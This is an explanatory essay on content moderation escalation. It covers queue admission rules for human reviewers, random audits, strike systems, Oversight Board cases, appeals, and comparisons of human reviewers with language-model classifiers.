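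Reviewers also catch different mistakes under the two rankings. Under toxicity-first, they mostly see posts that the model already rates as toxic, so they can prevent wrongful removals but rarely find a missed violation. They also spend their days on the worst material. Toxicity-first makes more sense on sites where a person must approve every removal, and for such sites Kivlichan and colleagues suggest trying a mixture of the two.

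Accuracy can be a misleading target when violations are rare. From Wikipedia to the news sites, the plain classifier's AUC fell from 0.97 to 0.78, but its accuracy rose from 92% to 96%. A program that never flagged anything would have been correct on about 97.5% of the news comments.

### Why "borderline" is a poor guide

Accuracy also gives every mistake the same weight, whether the post is a death threat or a rude joke. Lykouris and Weng instead model the harm each post does for every period it stays up, which is negative if the platform is better off with the post. In their model, the software can recognise a post's type, but only a reviewer can find out how harmful the individual post is.

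In this invented example, the period is one minute and there are two types of post. Type A posts are mild teasing. Keeping one does a net harm of 0.2 per minute with a probability of 60%, and −0.2 with a probability of 40%. Type B posts contain a violent threat. Most are real threats, but some are from victims quoting threats they received. Keeping one does a net harm of 5 per minute with a probability of 80%, and −10 with a probability of 20%.

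| | Average cost of keeping | Loss from keeping all | Loss from removing all | Share of removals that are wrong | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 40% | 0.08 |
| Type B | 2 | 4 | 2 | 20% | 2 |

Removing every type B post loses 20% × 10 = 2 per post for each minute, and keeping them all loses 80% × 5 = 4. The software should therefore remove them if there is no review. A review would avoid the loss of 2. Removal is also the better default for type A, but it loses only 40% × 0.2 = 0.08.

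Type A is the borderline type. Its average harm is almost zero, and the software is wrong about it twice as often as about type B. A platform that ranked posts by uncertainty would review type A first. That order is right under the accuracy formula, because each review of a type A post fixes twice as many mistakes, but reviewing a type B post prevents 25 times as much harm.

Most of this depends on the −10, which is a judgement about how much it matters that victims can show people the threats they get. If somebody at the platform set it at −1, removing all type B posts would lose only 0.2, and the advantage over type A would shrink from 25 times to 2.5 times.

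### When posts have to wait

In practice, posts arrive one after another, and in Lykouris and Weng's model both the arrival rate and the number of reviewers on shift vary over time. The software makes a provisional decision about each new post: it keeps the post if posts of that type do no net harm on average, and removes it otherwise. It also decides whether to add the post to the review queue. The provisional decision stands until a reviewer gets to the post. In the meantime, a threat that the software kept can go on frightening its target, and nobody can read a good post that it removed. Each post also has a lifetime, after which nobody would look at it and a review achieves nothing.

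Suppose one post arrives every minute, a review takes two minutes on average, and there is one reviewer. Each post has a lifetime of 100 minutes, and each minute under a provisional decision causes one unit of harm on average. Without any reviews, the average harm per post is 100 units. The reviewer can handle half the posts, so if those reviews were instant, the average would be 50.

If the platform sends everything to the reviewer, oldest first, the queue grows by one post every two minutes. After 100 minutes it holds 50 posts, so a new post will wait about 100 minutes, which is its entire lifetime. From then on, every review comes too late, and the average post costs 100, the same as with no reviewer, even though the reviewer works without a break.

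Reviewing the newest posts first would avoid this, but the older posts would never leave the queue, which amounts to refusing them a review without telling anyone.

Lykouris and Weng's solution is to limit who joins. A post enters the queue only if the loss that a review could avoid outweighs the congestion that the post would add. In slightly changed notation, the software admits it when

β × v × ℓ ≥ Q

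where v is the avoidable loss per minute (0.08 for type A and 2 for type B), ℓ is the post's lifetime, and Q is the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The constant β determines how long a queue the platform will accept. Lykouris and Weng set it to 1/√(Kℓ_max), where K is the number of types and ℓ_max is the longest lifetime.

The example with one reviewer has one type, so β is 0.1, and a post joins the queue if no more than 10 others are waiting. An admitted post then waits about 22 minutes for its decision, and the average cost falls to about 61. A shorter queue would lower the cost further here, because the posts arrive at regular intervals. On a real platform, waiting posts keep the reviewers busy when few new ones arrive.

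If types A and B both have lifetimes of 100 minutes, β is about 0.07. Type B posts can then join the queue as long as no more than 14 of them are waiting, while a type A post can join only if no other type A post is waiting. When a reviewer is free, the software multiplies the number of waiting posts of each type by how quickly people can review that type. It then gives the reviewer the oldest post of the type with the highest result.

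A large platform would have thousands of types, and hardly any posts in the queue would share one. Q would therefore nearly always be close to zero, and the software would admit far too many posts. To avoid this, Lykouris and Weng also give a version that counts all waiting posts with similar review times.

The rule works without forecasts of arrivals or staffing. When half the reviewers go home, the queue fills up and the software adds fewer posts to it. When they come back, it adds more. A fixed threshold would overload the reviewers on a busy evening and leave them idle on a quiet morning. The drawback, as with a moving threshold, is that identical posts can be treated differently a few hours apart.

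### How much the queue rule gains

Lykouris and Weng judge a policy by its regret, which is its average loss per period minus the loss of an idealised benchmark. The benchmark has the same number of reviewers, but its reviews involve no waiting. The 2024 version of the paper, which they revised in 2025, proves these bounds, leaving out constants and logarithms except in the last row:

| Policy | Regret |
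|---|---|
| Review nothing, or queue everything | in the worst case, at least proportional to ℓ_max |
| Balanced admission rule | at most proportional to w√(Kℓ_max) + K |
| Any deterministic policy whose rule does not change over time | in the worst case, at least √ℓ_max / 6 |

Here, w is the length of the time windows within which the benchmark must match admitted posts to available reviewers. If lifetimes become 100 times as long, the regret of reviewing nothing can grow a hundredfold, while the bound for the balanced rule grows about tenfold. The last row means that hardly any rule could improve on that square-root growth. In the worst case, the regret of a fixed threshold grows like that of reviewing nothing, since a surge might consist entirely of posts just outside the band that the threshold escalates. The bounds leave out the constants, so a platform cannot use them to work out how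 many reviewers to hire.

Lykouris and Weng also simulated 500,000 periods in which staffing alternated between nine reviewers for 4,000 periods and two for 1,000. Even nine reviewers could handle only three quarters of the posts that arrived. The balanced rule's regret stayed close to zero for lifetimes from 50 to 500 periods, while five simpler policies did much worse. One of the five adjusted its admissions to the exact arrival rates and staffing levels but ignored the queue. Its poor result suggests that a good shift plan does not remove the need to check how many posts are waiting.

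The model simplifies a lot by assuming that reviewers never make mistakes, that the software knows each post's lifetime in advance, and that a post does the same harm in its last minute as in its first. Many posts get most of their views early. For those, a wait of 22 minutes could reduce the benefit of a review by much more than 22%, so the platform should keep a shorter queue.

The software can also become less reliable through drift, as the world moves away from its training data. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) analyses escalation under these conditions. One of the policies it describes lowers the threshold for escalation during drift, so that more cases go to people and the queue grows for a while instead of the risk of errors. But beyond a critical combination of arrivals and drift, no policy can maintain the safety standard without the queue growing endlessly. If 120 cases an hour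 need a person to keep errors within the target and the reviewers can handle 100, the backlog grows by 20 an hour, however the platform ranks the cases. Until it has a better model, the platform must either find more reviewers or accept more errors.

### How platforms order their queues

Multiplying Meta's three ranking factors (severity, spread and likelihood of a violation) would roughly estimate the expected harm of leaving a post up. A credible threat that 100,000 people will see today would then come before an insult that 50 will see, even if the insult is more likely to break the rules. TikTok follows similar reasoning when it takes a second look at widely viewed videos. Meta has not published the weights, so outsiders cannot tell how much severity makes up for a small audience.

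This ranking works much better for posts that are still up than for wrongful removals. A removed post has stopped spreading. A high probability of a violation also means the removal was probably right, so the posts at the top of the list are those where a second look is least likely to help. If the software had already taken down the tram post, the woman would have little chance of a review under these three factors, unless Meta keeps a separate queue for appeals or estimates the audience the post would have had. Lykouris and Weng's calculation avoids the problem because it counts removing a good post as a loss, just as it does keeping a bad one.

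The three factors also leave out the time a review takes. If a video takes 10 minutes to review and a comment takes 30 seconds, the platform could review 20 comments instead of the video. The video should go first only if reviewing it prevents more harm than reviewing all 20 comments.

### Learning only from the cases people see

Reviewers' decisions often become training data, as they do at Meta, so the queue also determines what the model can learn. The model gets labels only for the posts that people reviewed, which researchers call selective sampling.

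Lykouris and Weng construct a case in which this goes badly wrong. A platform receives text posts, half of them harmful. Later it also receives videos, 95% of them harmful, which have a much shorter lifetime. The software has no data on videos, so it uses a standard method for learning under uncertainty, which assumes the largest avoidable loss that the data allow and admits posts for review on that basis. But a long queue of text posts has already formed when the first videos arrive, and since the software always picks from the longer queue, reviewers never get to a video. Without labels, the software's estimate of the average harm of a video stays at zero, and it leaves every video up.

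They simulated this for 100,000 periods, and the software sent no videos to reviewers. At the arrival rates they chose, about 38,000 videos would have arrived, about 36,000 of them harmful.

Each video review looks like a poor use of time. If the software had learned that 95% of videos were harmful, it would remove them all, and a review would save only 0.05 per period, compared with 0.5 for a text post. But it can't learn this until somebody reviews a few videos. A handful of labels would probably be enough to change the default from keeping videos to removing them, which would save 0.9 per period on every later video.

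Lykouris and Weng add a second queue for posts whose labels would improve the software's estimates. A post goes there if the software does not yet have enough data to determine whether posts of its type do more harm than good on average. The queue holds one post at a time, and reviewers take that post before any other. In the simulation, the software soon learned that the videos were harmful. According to their bounds, the number of these reviews grows only with the logarithm of time, so they should take up a shrinking share of the work. Reserving part of the staff for labelling would be simpler, but Lykouris and Weng object that a fixed share cannot adapt to changes in arrivals and may waste reviewers' time.

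How much the extra queue helps depends on how long posts stay in view. It helps less if videos disappear very quickly, because leaving them up does little damage, or if they last nearly as long as text posts, because reviewers will get to some of them anyway. The method also assumes that a type, once learned, stays the same. A platform where people keep inventing new meanings for old words would have to keep checking types the software has already learned.

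### Random audits of confident decisions

The learning queue works only if the software's estimates reflect its lack of data, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. Kivlichan and colleagues warn that a classifier may come to rely on particular words or features of a dialect and then make confident mistakes about reclaimed slurs and posts that respond to hate speech. They had hoped one of their training methods would reduce this kind of bias, but it made calibration on the news comments worse.

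If the tram post had scored 0.97 instead of 0.72, it would have been near the end of a review queue ranked by doubt. The software would have removed it at once, and unless the woman appealed, the model would have received no label correcting its mistake. The same would happen to the next person who quoted the slur.

A platform can find such mistakes by having people review a random sample of the model's high-confidence decisions, but this is an inefficient way to catch individual errors. On the invented platform described earlier, 910 posts scored below 0.40 and stayed up, and 8 of them broke the rules. A random 100 of those posts would contain about one missed violation, compared with about 21 in 100 posts from the doubtful band.

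Audits are much better than appeals for measuring how often the model is wrong. If 100 randomly chosen automatic removals include 9 mistakes, the true share of mistaken removals is probably between 5% and 16%. Appeals cannot provide that number because they are not a random sample. Missed violations are even harder to count through appeals, since somebody has to see the post and report it.

The platform can audit some decisions more heavily than others as long as it records the rates. If it checks one in 100 automatic removals and one in 10,000 posts that it left up, each wrongful removal it finds represents about 100, and each missed violation represents about 10,000. It might check one in ten removals of posts with a listed slur, because an ordinary random sample would contain too few of them to reveal a problem with how the system handles quoted slurs.

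Rare mistakes take many audits to measure. If 300 audited decisions contain no mistakes, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. But auditing need not reduce accuracy much. In the example with 10,000 posts and 200 reviews, moving 20 of the reviews from doubtful posts to a random sample would leave about 8 more mistakes uncorrected, or fewer if the platform takes those reviews from the least doubtful posts. After 15 such batches, the platform would have 300 audits.

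## Which cases should reach a person however confident the model is?

A platform that audits one in 100 of its automatic removals can measure how often it makes mistakes, but it will probably miss the one that wrongly closes a particular user's account. Some decisions do so much damage when they are wrong that a person should review all of them. In other cases the model's confidence is irrelevant because it classifies one post at a time, and the problem lies in the rule or in earlier posts.

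### Severe consequences

The cost rule already answers part of this question. If wrongly closing an account does as much harm as 500 reviews cost, a review is worth its cost whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%, so a model that is 99% sure should still escalate. The model could act alone only above 99.8%, and a platform can rarely verify that level of accuracy, because it would need about 1,500 audited decisions with no mistakes to show that the error rate is below 0.2%. Yadav's audit showed that the platform can't take the score on trust either. It is simpler to ignore the score and send every such case to a person.

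Reports to the police and threats to life, like account closures, should reach a person however confident the model is. In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that AI would take over more enforcement, but that people would keep a key role in decisions such as appeals against account closures and reports to law enforcement. On a companion page, *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta goes further and says that people make the final decision on those appeals.

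Under this promise, software may still close an account, and a person has to decide only if the user appeals. Meta lets people appeal its decisions on harassment "unless there are extreme safety concerns". If the same exception applies to account closures, innocent people could be unable to appeal the most damaging accusations.

Meta plans to put AI first only where it has consistently outperformed the existing system in tests. In one early test, the new software caught twice as much sexual solicitation as the review teams did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. Where AI is more accurate than reviewers, accuracy alone is a poor reason to reserve a decision for people. The reviewer must be able to do more than apply the rule accurately, such as reopen old strikes or question whether the rule fits the case.

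The expense of human review is a weaker objection than one might expect. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Facebook, Instagram and Threads sent over 2.6 million reports of child sexual exploitation in the last quarter of 2025 to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American clearing house that passes them to the police. The March announcement doesn't make clear whether people will check each report. Spending a minute on each would have taken about 43,000 hours that quarter, the full-time work of some 80 people, who would be a tiny fraction of Meta's reviewers. The greater drawback might be that those people would have to look at the material.

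When a post involves a threat to life, waiting for a reviewer can be dangerous. The software should probably hide the post at once and alert a reviewer, since hiding a harmless post for an hour does its author very little harm.

### Public importance and gaps in the rules

In October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) criticised Meta over two political cases. Ahead of the US midterm elections, Meta had wrongly acted against an Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement opposed to President Trump. Meta has a programme called cross-check that guarantees human review before it acts against certain important accounts, and the Board could not tell why the No Kings accounts were not in it. Meta had also over-enforced its fraud policies against the advertising accounts of Brazil's president, Lula da Silva, during an election. The Board thought this case should have gone to an internal team of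 experts.

*Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement* (Combs, 2026) reports that Meta blamed technical glitches. If that is right, a better confidence score might not have helped, but requiring a person to approve the removal could have stopped it whatever the cause. Such glitches do happen; in late 2025, a bug at Meta briefly more than doubled wrongful removals.

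Somebody has to draw up a list like cross-check in advance, so it favours established institutions and can miss a movement that became important last week. A platform could add a trigger based on events, so that a person reviews any closure of an account whose owner is organising a protest or standing in an election that month.

Public importance can also change whether a post should be removed. Under Meta's *Community Standards*, the company sometimes leaves up content that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. A model can therefore be 99% sure that a politician's post breaks a rule, and be correct, even though the post should stay up.

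High confidence is just as unhelpful when the rule is wrong or incomplete, as it was with "tugeges" in Kenya. In a case that the Board took up in December 2026, an Instagram account's profile picture showed leaders of the Iron Guard, a Romanian fascist organisation, and its name contained a racial slur. The account had no other posts. According to the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026), Meta would have removed only the picture if it had been an ordinary post, but it closed the account because it read the profile picture as a statement of what the account was for. A human reviewer had found the violation and the user never appealed, but Meta referred the decision to the Board because it finds such profiles hard to assess. A case like this needs someone with the authority to say what the rule should be, which an ordinary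 reviewer doesn't have.

### When each post is harmless alone

Suppose a man who read the tram post starts replying to everything the woman publishes, with comments like "Still taking the tram?" and "Nice coat today." The model scores each reply at 0.03, which is reasonable, because a friend could write the same thing. After a month there are forty replies, the last few from a new account he opened when she blocked him, and she has stopped taking the tram. The model missed the harassment because it scored each reply separately.

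In a persistent case, a user, a target or a dispute keeps coming back, and no single post shows the problem. Repeated unwanted contact is one example. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy protects everyone from it, whatever the messages contain. To apply that rule, software has to count contacts between two people instead of scoring sentences, and even then it can't tell whether the contact is unwanted. The target can, and for some kinds of harassment Meta acts only if the target reports it.

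Creators on YouTube raised the same problem years ago. In *An update to our harassment policy* (2019), YouTube accepted that harassment can be a pattern across many videos or comments, even if no single video breaks the rules. Channels that repeatedly came close to breaking the rules would lose their advertising income, and could be removed if they continued. The current version, YouTube's *Harassment & cyberbullying policies*, still allows penalties for repeatedly abusing someone across several uploads, but only "in some rare cases".

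If 200 people send one message each to the same person, counting by sender fails, so messages have to be counted by target. Meta's *Advancing Our Policies on Online Bullying and Harassment* (2021) introduced a rule against coordinated mass harassment of people at heightened risk of offline harm, such as government dissidents. The rule applies even if each message would be acceptable alone. Meta needs extra context to enforce it, so a model that scores messages one by one will not be enough.

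Other software can gather much of the evidence a reviewer needs. Meta described a system that prevented an account takeover by combining a login from a new place, a changed password and edits to the profile, each of which would look harmless to a reviewer on its own. A similar system could show a reviewer the forty replies, the block and the new account together. It might do this when a target reports the same person for the third time, or when a new account contacts the target soon after a block.

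That trigger should lead to a review, not directly to a penalty, because a tenant who asks the mayor every week about the same broken lift is also persistent, and harassers can file repeated reports against their target. It is hard to know how often Meta misses persistent harassment, because its published estimate of the prevalence of bullying excludes cases that need deeper context.

### How strikes add up

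Platforms usually deal with repeat offenders by counting strikes, which are marks against an account for violations. The table combines Meta's *Restricting accounts* and *Counting strikes* with YouTube's current rules.

| | Facebook | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| First violation | strike one, a warning | usually a warning without a strike |
| Early penalties | strikes 2 to 6: temporary loss of some features | strike 1: no posting for a week |
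| Later penalties | strikes 7, 8 and 9: no posting for 1, 3 and 7 days | strike 2: no posting for two weeks |
| Highest step | strike 10 and above: no posting for 30 days | strike 3: YouTube may remove the channel |
| Strikes expire after | one year | 90 days |

Facebook also closes accounts that continue after repeated warnings, and both companies can close an account after one very severe violation.

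A strike count includes only the violations the platform believes it has found. The man with the forty polite replies has no strikes, and a user the model keeps wrongly flagging may have several.

Suppose a user never breaks a rule, but each post has a 2% chance of a wrongful strike, and the platform closes an account at three strikes. The user writes 100 posts before any strike expires. If the errors are independent, we get the chance of closure by subtracting the chances of no strikes, one strike and two strikes from 1:

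P(3 or more) = 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ − 100 × 0.02 × 0.98⁹⁹ − 4,950 × 0.02² × 0.98⁹⁸

= 1 − 0.133 − 0.271 − 0.273 ≈ 0.32

If a system wrongly flags 2% of an innocent user's posts and three strikes close an account, about one such user in three would lose the account over 100 posts. When the first mistake brings only a warning, as on YouTube, it takes four mistakes to lose the account, and the figure falls to 14%. Letting strikes expire after 90 days helps more. If the user spreads the 100 posts evenly over a year, a given 90-day period contains about 25 of them, and the chance of at least three wrongful strikes in that period is only 1.3%.

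The 2% is far too high for an average user of a large platform. Meta reports that it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content on Facebook and Instagram. At 0.1% per post, the chance of three wrongful strikes in 100 posts is about 0.015%, or one user in 6,700.

But this relies heavily on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake about one post doesn't make a mistake about the same user's next post more likely. People tend to write about the same subjects in the same words, so a model that misclassifies one post will often misclassify similar ones. Suppose the 100 posts form 20 groups of five similar posts, and the model gets each group entirely right or entirely wrong. Getting one group wrong is then enough to close the account.

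| Chance of a wrongful strike per post | Chance of closure if errors are independent | Chance of closure if groups of five share errors |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 32% | 33% |
| 0.1% | 0.015% | 2.0% |

The grouping makes closure about 130 times as likely at 0.1%, but it hardly matters at 2%, because the typical user already gets two wrongful strikes.

Errors can also concentrate on certain people while the platform's average error rate looks excellent. An average of 0.1% might mean 2% for one user in twenty, perhaps those who often quote slurs used against them, and zero for everyone else. Even if each user's errors were independent, about 1.6% of all users would then lose their accounts, all of them from that group.

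Meta limits the damage somewhat. If it removes several posts at once without a separate notice for each, it may count them as one strike, and it cancels a strike when it reverses the decision behind it. However, past strikes can also influence human reviewers. When users report an account, Meta looks at its strike history along with the profile and a few recent posts, so three wrongful strikes can make an innocent user look like a repeat offender. A reviewer deciding whether to close an account should therefore re-examine the posts behind the strikes.

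The threshold for removing a post should also depend on the author's strikes. On the invented platform, a removal threshold of 0.90 implied that a wrongful removal cost as much as 10 reviews. If the next strike will close the account, the 500 reviews assumed earlier raise that cost to 510, and the threshold becomes 1 − 1/510, or 0.998. The software could remove a post that scores 0.95 if its author has no strikes, but would have to send the same post to a reviewer if the author has two.

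### A permanently closed account

*Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures*, published in June 2026, is the Oversight Board's first decision about the closure of a whole account. It concerns an Instagram account with over 70,000 followers. Meta had restricted the account ten times, seven of those times for 30 days, but the restrictions only stopped the owner from broadcasting live. He could keep posting because Meta does not temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its content rules.

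Two of his posts showed a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. Meta did not review either promptly. The journalist happened to know people who worked at Meta and complained to them. After a first internal review, Meta removed a different post, which called her a whore, and added a strike. Only a second review found the threats, and Meta then closed the account permanently. The account was close to the strike limit but still under it, so it would have stayed open based on strikes alone.

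The Board agreed with closing the account because the threats were severe enough to justify it. But it found that Meta had failed to give either the journalist or the account holder due process, meaning fair treatment in how a decision is reached. The delay exposed the journalist to what the Board called intolerable risk, and a target without her contacts would have had no recourse. The account holder might have had more chances to change his behaviour if Meta had acted sooner. This second finding is more speculative, because he had ignored many warnings and made no statement to the Board.

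Users would also have had trouble finding out what the rules were. Meta's *Disabling accounts* mentions 30-day restrictions after five strikes, while its page on restrictions says they come after ten. The Board found that reviewers had no clear framework for threats serious enough to close an account at once. They had only broad factors such as "user behavior and recent activity", which different people could apply very differently. They also had no option between permanent closure and another strike. The Board suggested a long but temporary suspension where there are mitigating factors.

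Over 750 people and organisations sent comments that met the Board's terms. Many were users who had lost their accounts. Meta had accused some of them of posting child sexual exploitation material, which they denied. Others said Meta had rejected their appeals within moments. These people chose to write in, and the Board treats their stories as anecdotal, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

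The Board responded that an appeal is not effective if it puts the same inputs through the same automated process. It wants users to be able to give written reasons, and human review to be prioritized "in edge cases", especially where one violation closes an account. "Edge cases" may be too narrow. If the model wrongly flags a violation with 99% confidence, the software that sorts appeals will not classify it as an edge case. Because this was a pilot case, the Board issued guiding principles rather than formal recommendations.

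### Appeals and what they reveal

An appeal is an escalation that the user starts, so it can reach a person even when the model has no doubt. It also adds information, because somebody who knows what the post meant believes the decision was wrong. *Appeals by Reporters*, from Tumblr's owner Automattic, also counts appeals by users against moderation of their own content and accounts in the EU. The company approved 3,488 and rejected 3,935, so 47% succeeded, excluding duplicates.

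Successful appeals slow the build-up of wrongful strikes. If appeals cancel half of these strikes in time, the 2% in the example becomes 1%, and the innocent user's chance of losing the account falls from 32% to 8%.

A successful appeal corrects one decision, but a series of them about the same image suggests an error earlier in the moderation process. In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a person on the ground. A reviewer later added the cartoon to a database of forbidden images by mistake. Meta's software converts each image in such a database into a string of data called a hash, and can then remove matching images automatically. Two reviewers were supposed to agree before an image went into this kind of database.

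In January 2022 the software removed the user's comment. The user appealed and lost, because Meta now decided that the cartoon broke a different rule. But 210 of the 215 people who appealed against removals of the image won, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022). Yet the cartoon stayed in the database, and the software kept removing new copies while reviewers restored old ones. The successful appeals had set off an alert to Meta's engineers, but a month later nobody had dealt with it. Meta removed the image from the database and reversed the remaining removals and strikes only after the Board picked up the case.

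An automatic trigger could have suspended the cartoon from the database much earlier. About 30% of appeals in the EU succeed, according to eucrim's figures. If appeals against correctly listed images succeeded that often, which is surely an overestimate, the chance that the first five would all succeed would be 0.3⁵, or 0.24%. A platform that suspended an image after its first five appeals all succeeded would therefore wrongly suspend at most about 240 of every 100,000 correct entries, and a person could recheck those in a few hours. With a success rate of 98%, there is a 90% chance that the cartoon's first five appeals would have triggered a suspension.

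Meta has built something similar. Its reply to the Board, *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, described an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses a database entry after a small number of successful appeals so that people can review it again. This is better than an alert that an engineer can overlook, because the removals stop while the entry awaits review. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt the feature. It declined to publish error rates for the databases, arguing that the numbers would be misleading without context.

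The same trigger can apply to a slur list or a written rule, but only if reviewers reverse the decisions made under it. If every moderator had upheld the removal of "tugeges", as the moderator in the Kenyan case did, the count of successful appeals would have stayed at zero. To find a bad rule that reviewers apply correctly, a platform would also have to look at rejected appeals, particularly when many users give the same explanation for a word.

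Appeals also depend on people filing them. The Colombian user's comment had three views in the 16 months before its removal, and few people would appeal the removal of a comment like that. We can't calculate what share of people appealed, because Meta barred the Board from publishing the total number of removals. If one person in twenty appealed, 215 appeals would mean about 4,300 removals. Appealing to an outside body may not get the post reviewed by a person either. Appeals Centre Europe reports many cases in which the platform did not send the content, so the centre decided in the user's favour by default.

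People targeted by violations that the model misses are often worse off than people whose posts are removed. When a platform removes a post, it normally tells the person who wrote it, who then knows that there is something to appeal. The target gets no notice of abuse that the model has passed as harmless, so the target or somebody else has to find and report it. EU law lets people who report content appeal, but an appeal helps only if somebody reads it. Columbia Global Freedom of Expression's *Explicit AI Images of Female Public Figures* (2024) describes an Instagram user who reported an AI-generated image of an Indian public figure as pornography. Meta's system closed the report after 48 hours without review, then automatically closed the appeal. Meta removed the image and disabled the account that posted it only after the user appealed to the Oversight Board and the Board selected the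 case.

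## Do human reviewers decide better than the model?

Reviewers make mistakes too. A reviewer put the Colombian police cartoon into Meta's database of forbidden images, and three moderators misjudged the Arabic post that reclaimed insults.

As with single posts, the value of escalation depends on the gap between the model's error rate and the reviewers'. If the model is wrong about a share m of the reviewed cases and reviewers about a share e, the gain in accuracy over all posts is

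share reviewed × (m − e)

In the earlier example, people reviewed 2% of posts. The model was wrong about 40% of those posts (m) and the reviewers about 10% (e), so review lowered the overall error rate by 0.6 percentage points. If the reviewers were also wrong about 40%, review would not change the error rate, and if they were wrong about 50%, it would add 20 mistakes in every 10,000 posts.

Both rates refer to the escalated cases only. A reviewer who judges 97% of ordinary posts correctly may do much worse on a queue that software has filled with doubtful ones. The model's error rate in the queue can also fall because its mistakes have moved to posts that aren't escalated. In an experiment on TikTok hate speech, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) compared classifiers trained on human labels with classifiers trained on labels from language models. The model labels cost $29 and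 gave better results than $316 worth of human labels for three of the four classifiers tested. But classifiers trained on model labels made 11–30% of their errors with over 90% confidence when the labels came from one language model and 21–39% when they came from another, compared with 2–14% for classifiers trained on human labels. Reviewers who see only low-confidence posts could not correct those errors.

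### What counts as correct

Measuring e requires a set of correct answers. At the image-sharing site Pinterest, specialists in the company's policies label a reference set, and the company scores both reviewers and models against it (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*). A decision counts as correct if it matches the specialists' reading of the written policy. By that standard, the moderator who upheld the removal of "tugeges" made no mistake.

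In *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) used such sets to compare several language models with a trained non-specialist reviewer in two policy areas, which they call A and B. The table gives differences from a single reviewer in percentage points, so a minus sign means fewer mistakes.

| | A: violations missed | A: permitted content flagged | B: violations missed | B: permitted content flagged |
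|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of three reviewers | −3.3 | −1.9 | −2.8 | −1.3 |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning | +8.0 | −2.7 | +7.5 | −0.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −4.0 | +3.3 | −8.2 | +3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +14.0 | −2.7 | +4.1 | +2.1 |
| Majority of three model answers | +5.0 | −2.7 | +0.4 | +0.6 |

Dobi and colleagues write that the best single models do modestly worse than one reviewer, but Gemini did better than the reviewer in their own figures. We scored each by subtracting the share of permitted content flagged from the share of violations found. Gemini beat the single reviewer by 0.7 percentage points in area A and by 4.5 in area B, where three reviewers voting together beat the single reviewer by 4.2. The other two models did worse than the single reviewer in both areas.

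Instructions mattered about as much as the choice of model. When GPT-5.4 got the complete policy document in area A, its rate of missed violations went from 8.0 points above the reviewer's to 2.0 points below it, but it also went from flagging less permitted content than the reviewer to flagging more. Whether a model does better than a platform's reviewers therefore depends on how the platform instructs it and which kind of error the platform minds more.

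Pinterest keeps its absolute error rates confidential, but the published differences imply a minimum error rate for human reviewers. In Tian and colleagues' test on adult content, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate was 22.6 percentage points lower than a single reviewer's. A miss rate can't be below zero, so the reviewer must have missed at least 22.6% of the violations. About half the items in the set were violations, so the reviewer misjudged at least about 11% of all items. The specialists deliberately included many edge cases, so the set is a poor guide to ordinary posts but a reasonable one to the posts that a platform would escalate.

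The same test shows how a summary score can mislead. Researchers often report F1, which combines precision with recall, the share of violations found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only 2.7 points below the reviewer on F1, although the share of permitted content it flagged was 57.2 points higher. F1 doesn't count permitted content that is correctly left alone, so a model can flag nearly everything and still score well on a set where half the items are violations.

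Human reviewers had a much clearer lead at Zefr, the advertising company behind the meta-model. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) report that professional reviewers had an F1 of 0.98 on 1,500 videos, while the best of six models had 0.91. The reviewers cost $974, and one of the two best models cost $28. The gap depended heavily on the type of rule. GPT-4o found 92% of the videos about drugs, alcohol and tobacco but only 64% of those about death, injury and military conflict, while reviewers found 96% or more in every category.

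This comparison favours the reviewers because the correct answers were their own labels, after a senior colleague had checked a sample and corrected any that looked wrong. A reviewer's mistake counted only if the colleague caught it, while a model lost points whenever it disagreed with the label. The models are also old and had no examples to learn from.

Outsiders can set the standard instead, but they may read a policy differently from the people who enforce it. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two co-authors labelled posts from the social network Bluesky, where people and software moderate together. They judged 2.7% of a random sample unsafe, and found nothing unsafe in 16.3% of the posts that Bluesky had moderated. Bluesky probably moderated some of those posts by mistake, and others may reflect disagreements about what the policy means.

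### Other languages and quoted slurs

Most of these tests use datasets in which violations are common. Violations are rare on a real platform, which makes the task much harder for the model. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, had native speakers label 540,000 tweets in eight languages, all posted on one day in September 2022. Three people judged each tweet under Twitter's policy at the time. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

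Among 100,000 tweets, 290 are hateful. A classifier that finds 80% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would catch 232 hateful tweets and flag 997 harmless ones, so only 19% of its flags would be right. In the actual test, no threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1 found most of the hateful tweets only by also flagging many harmless ones.

Results were particularly poor in non-European languages. They were also worse in English than in several other European languages, so the amount of training data can't fully explain the differences. Many false alarms were tweets that were crude or aggressive but didn't attack a protected group. Others quoted or mentioned hate speech, as the tram post does.

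Tonneau and colleagues conclude that software should rank tweets and people should decide. The ranking worked well, with about half of all hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. But the labels they treated as correct came from human annotators, who agreed with one another only moderately, so we can't use the audit to estimate how often a paid moderator would get these tweets wrong.

There may also be no human reviewer available. In a simulation using Twitter's reported staffing levels, moderators could prevent only 24.5% of users' exposure to hate on average, and Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained "effectively unmoderated". For speakers of those languages, the alternative to a mediocre model might be no review at all, which is much easier to improve on than a good reviewer.

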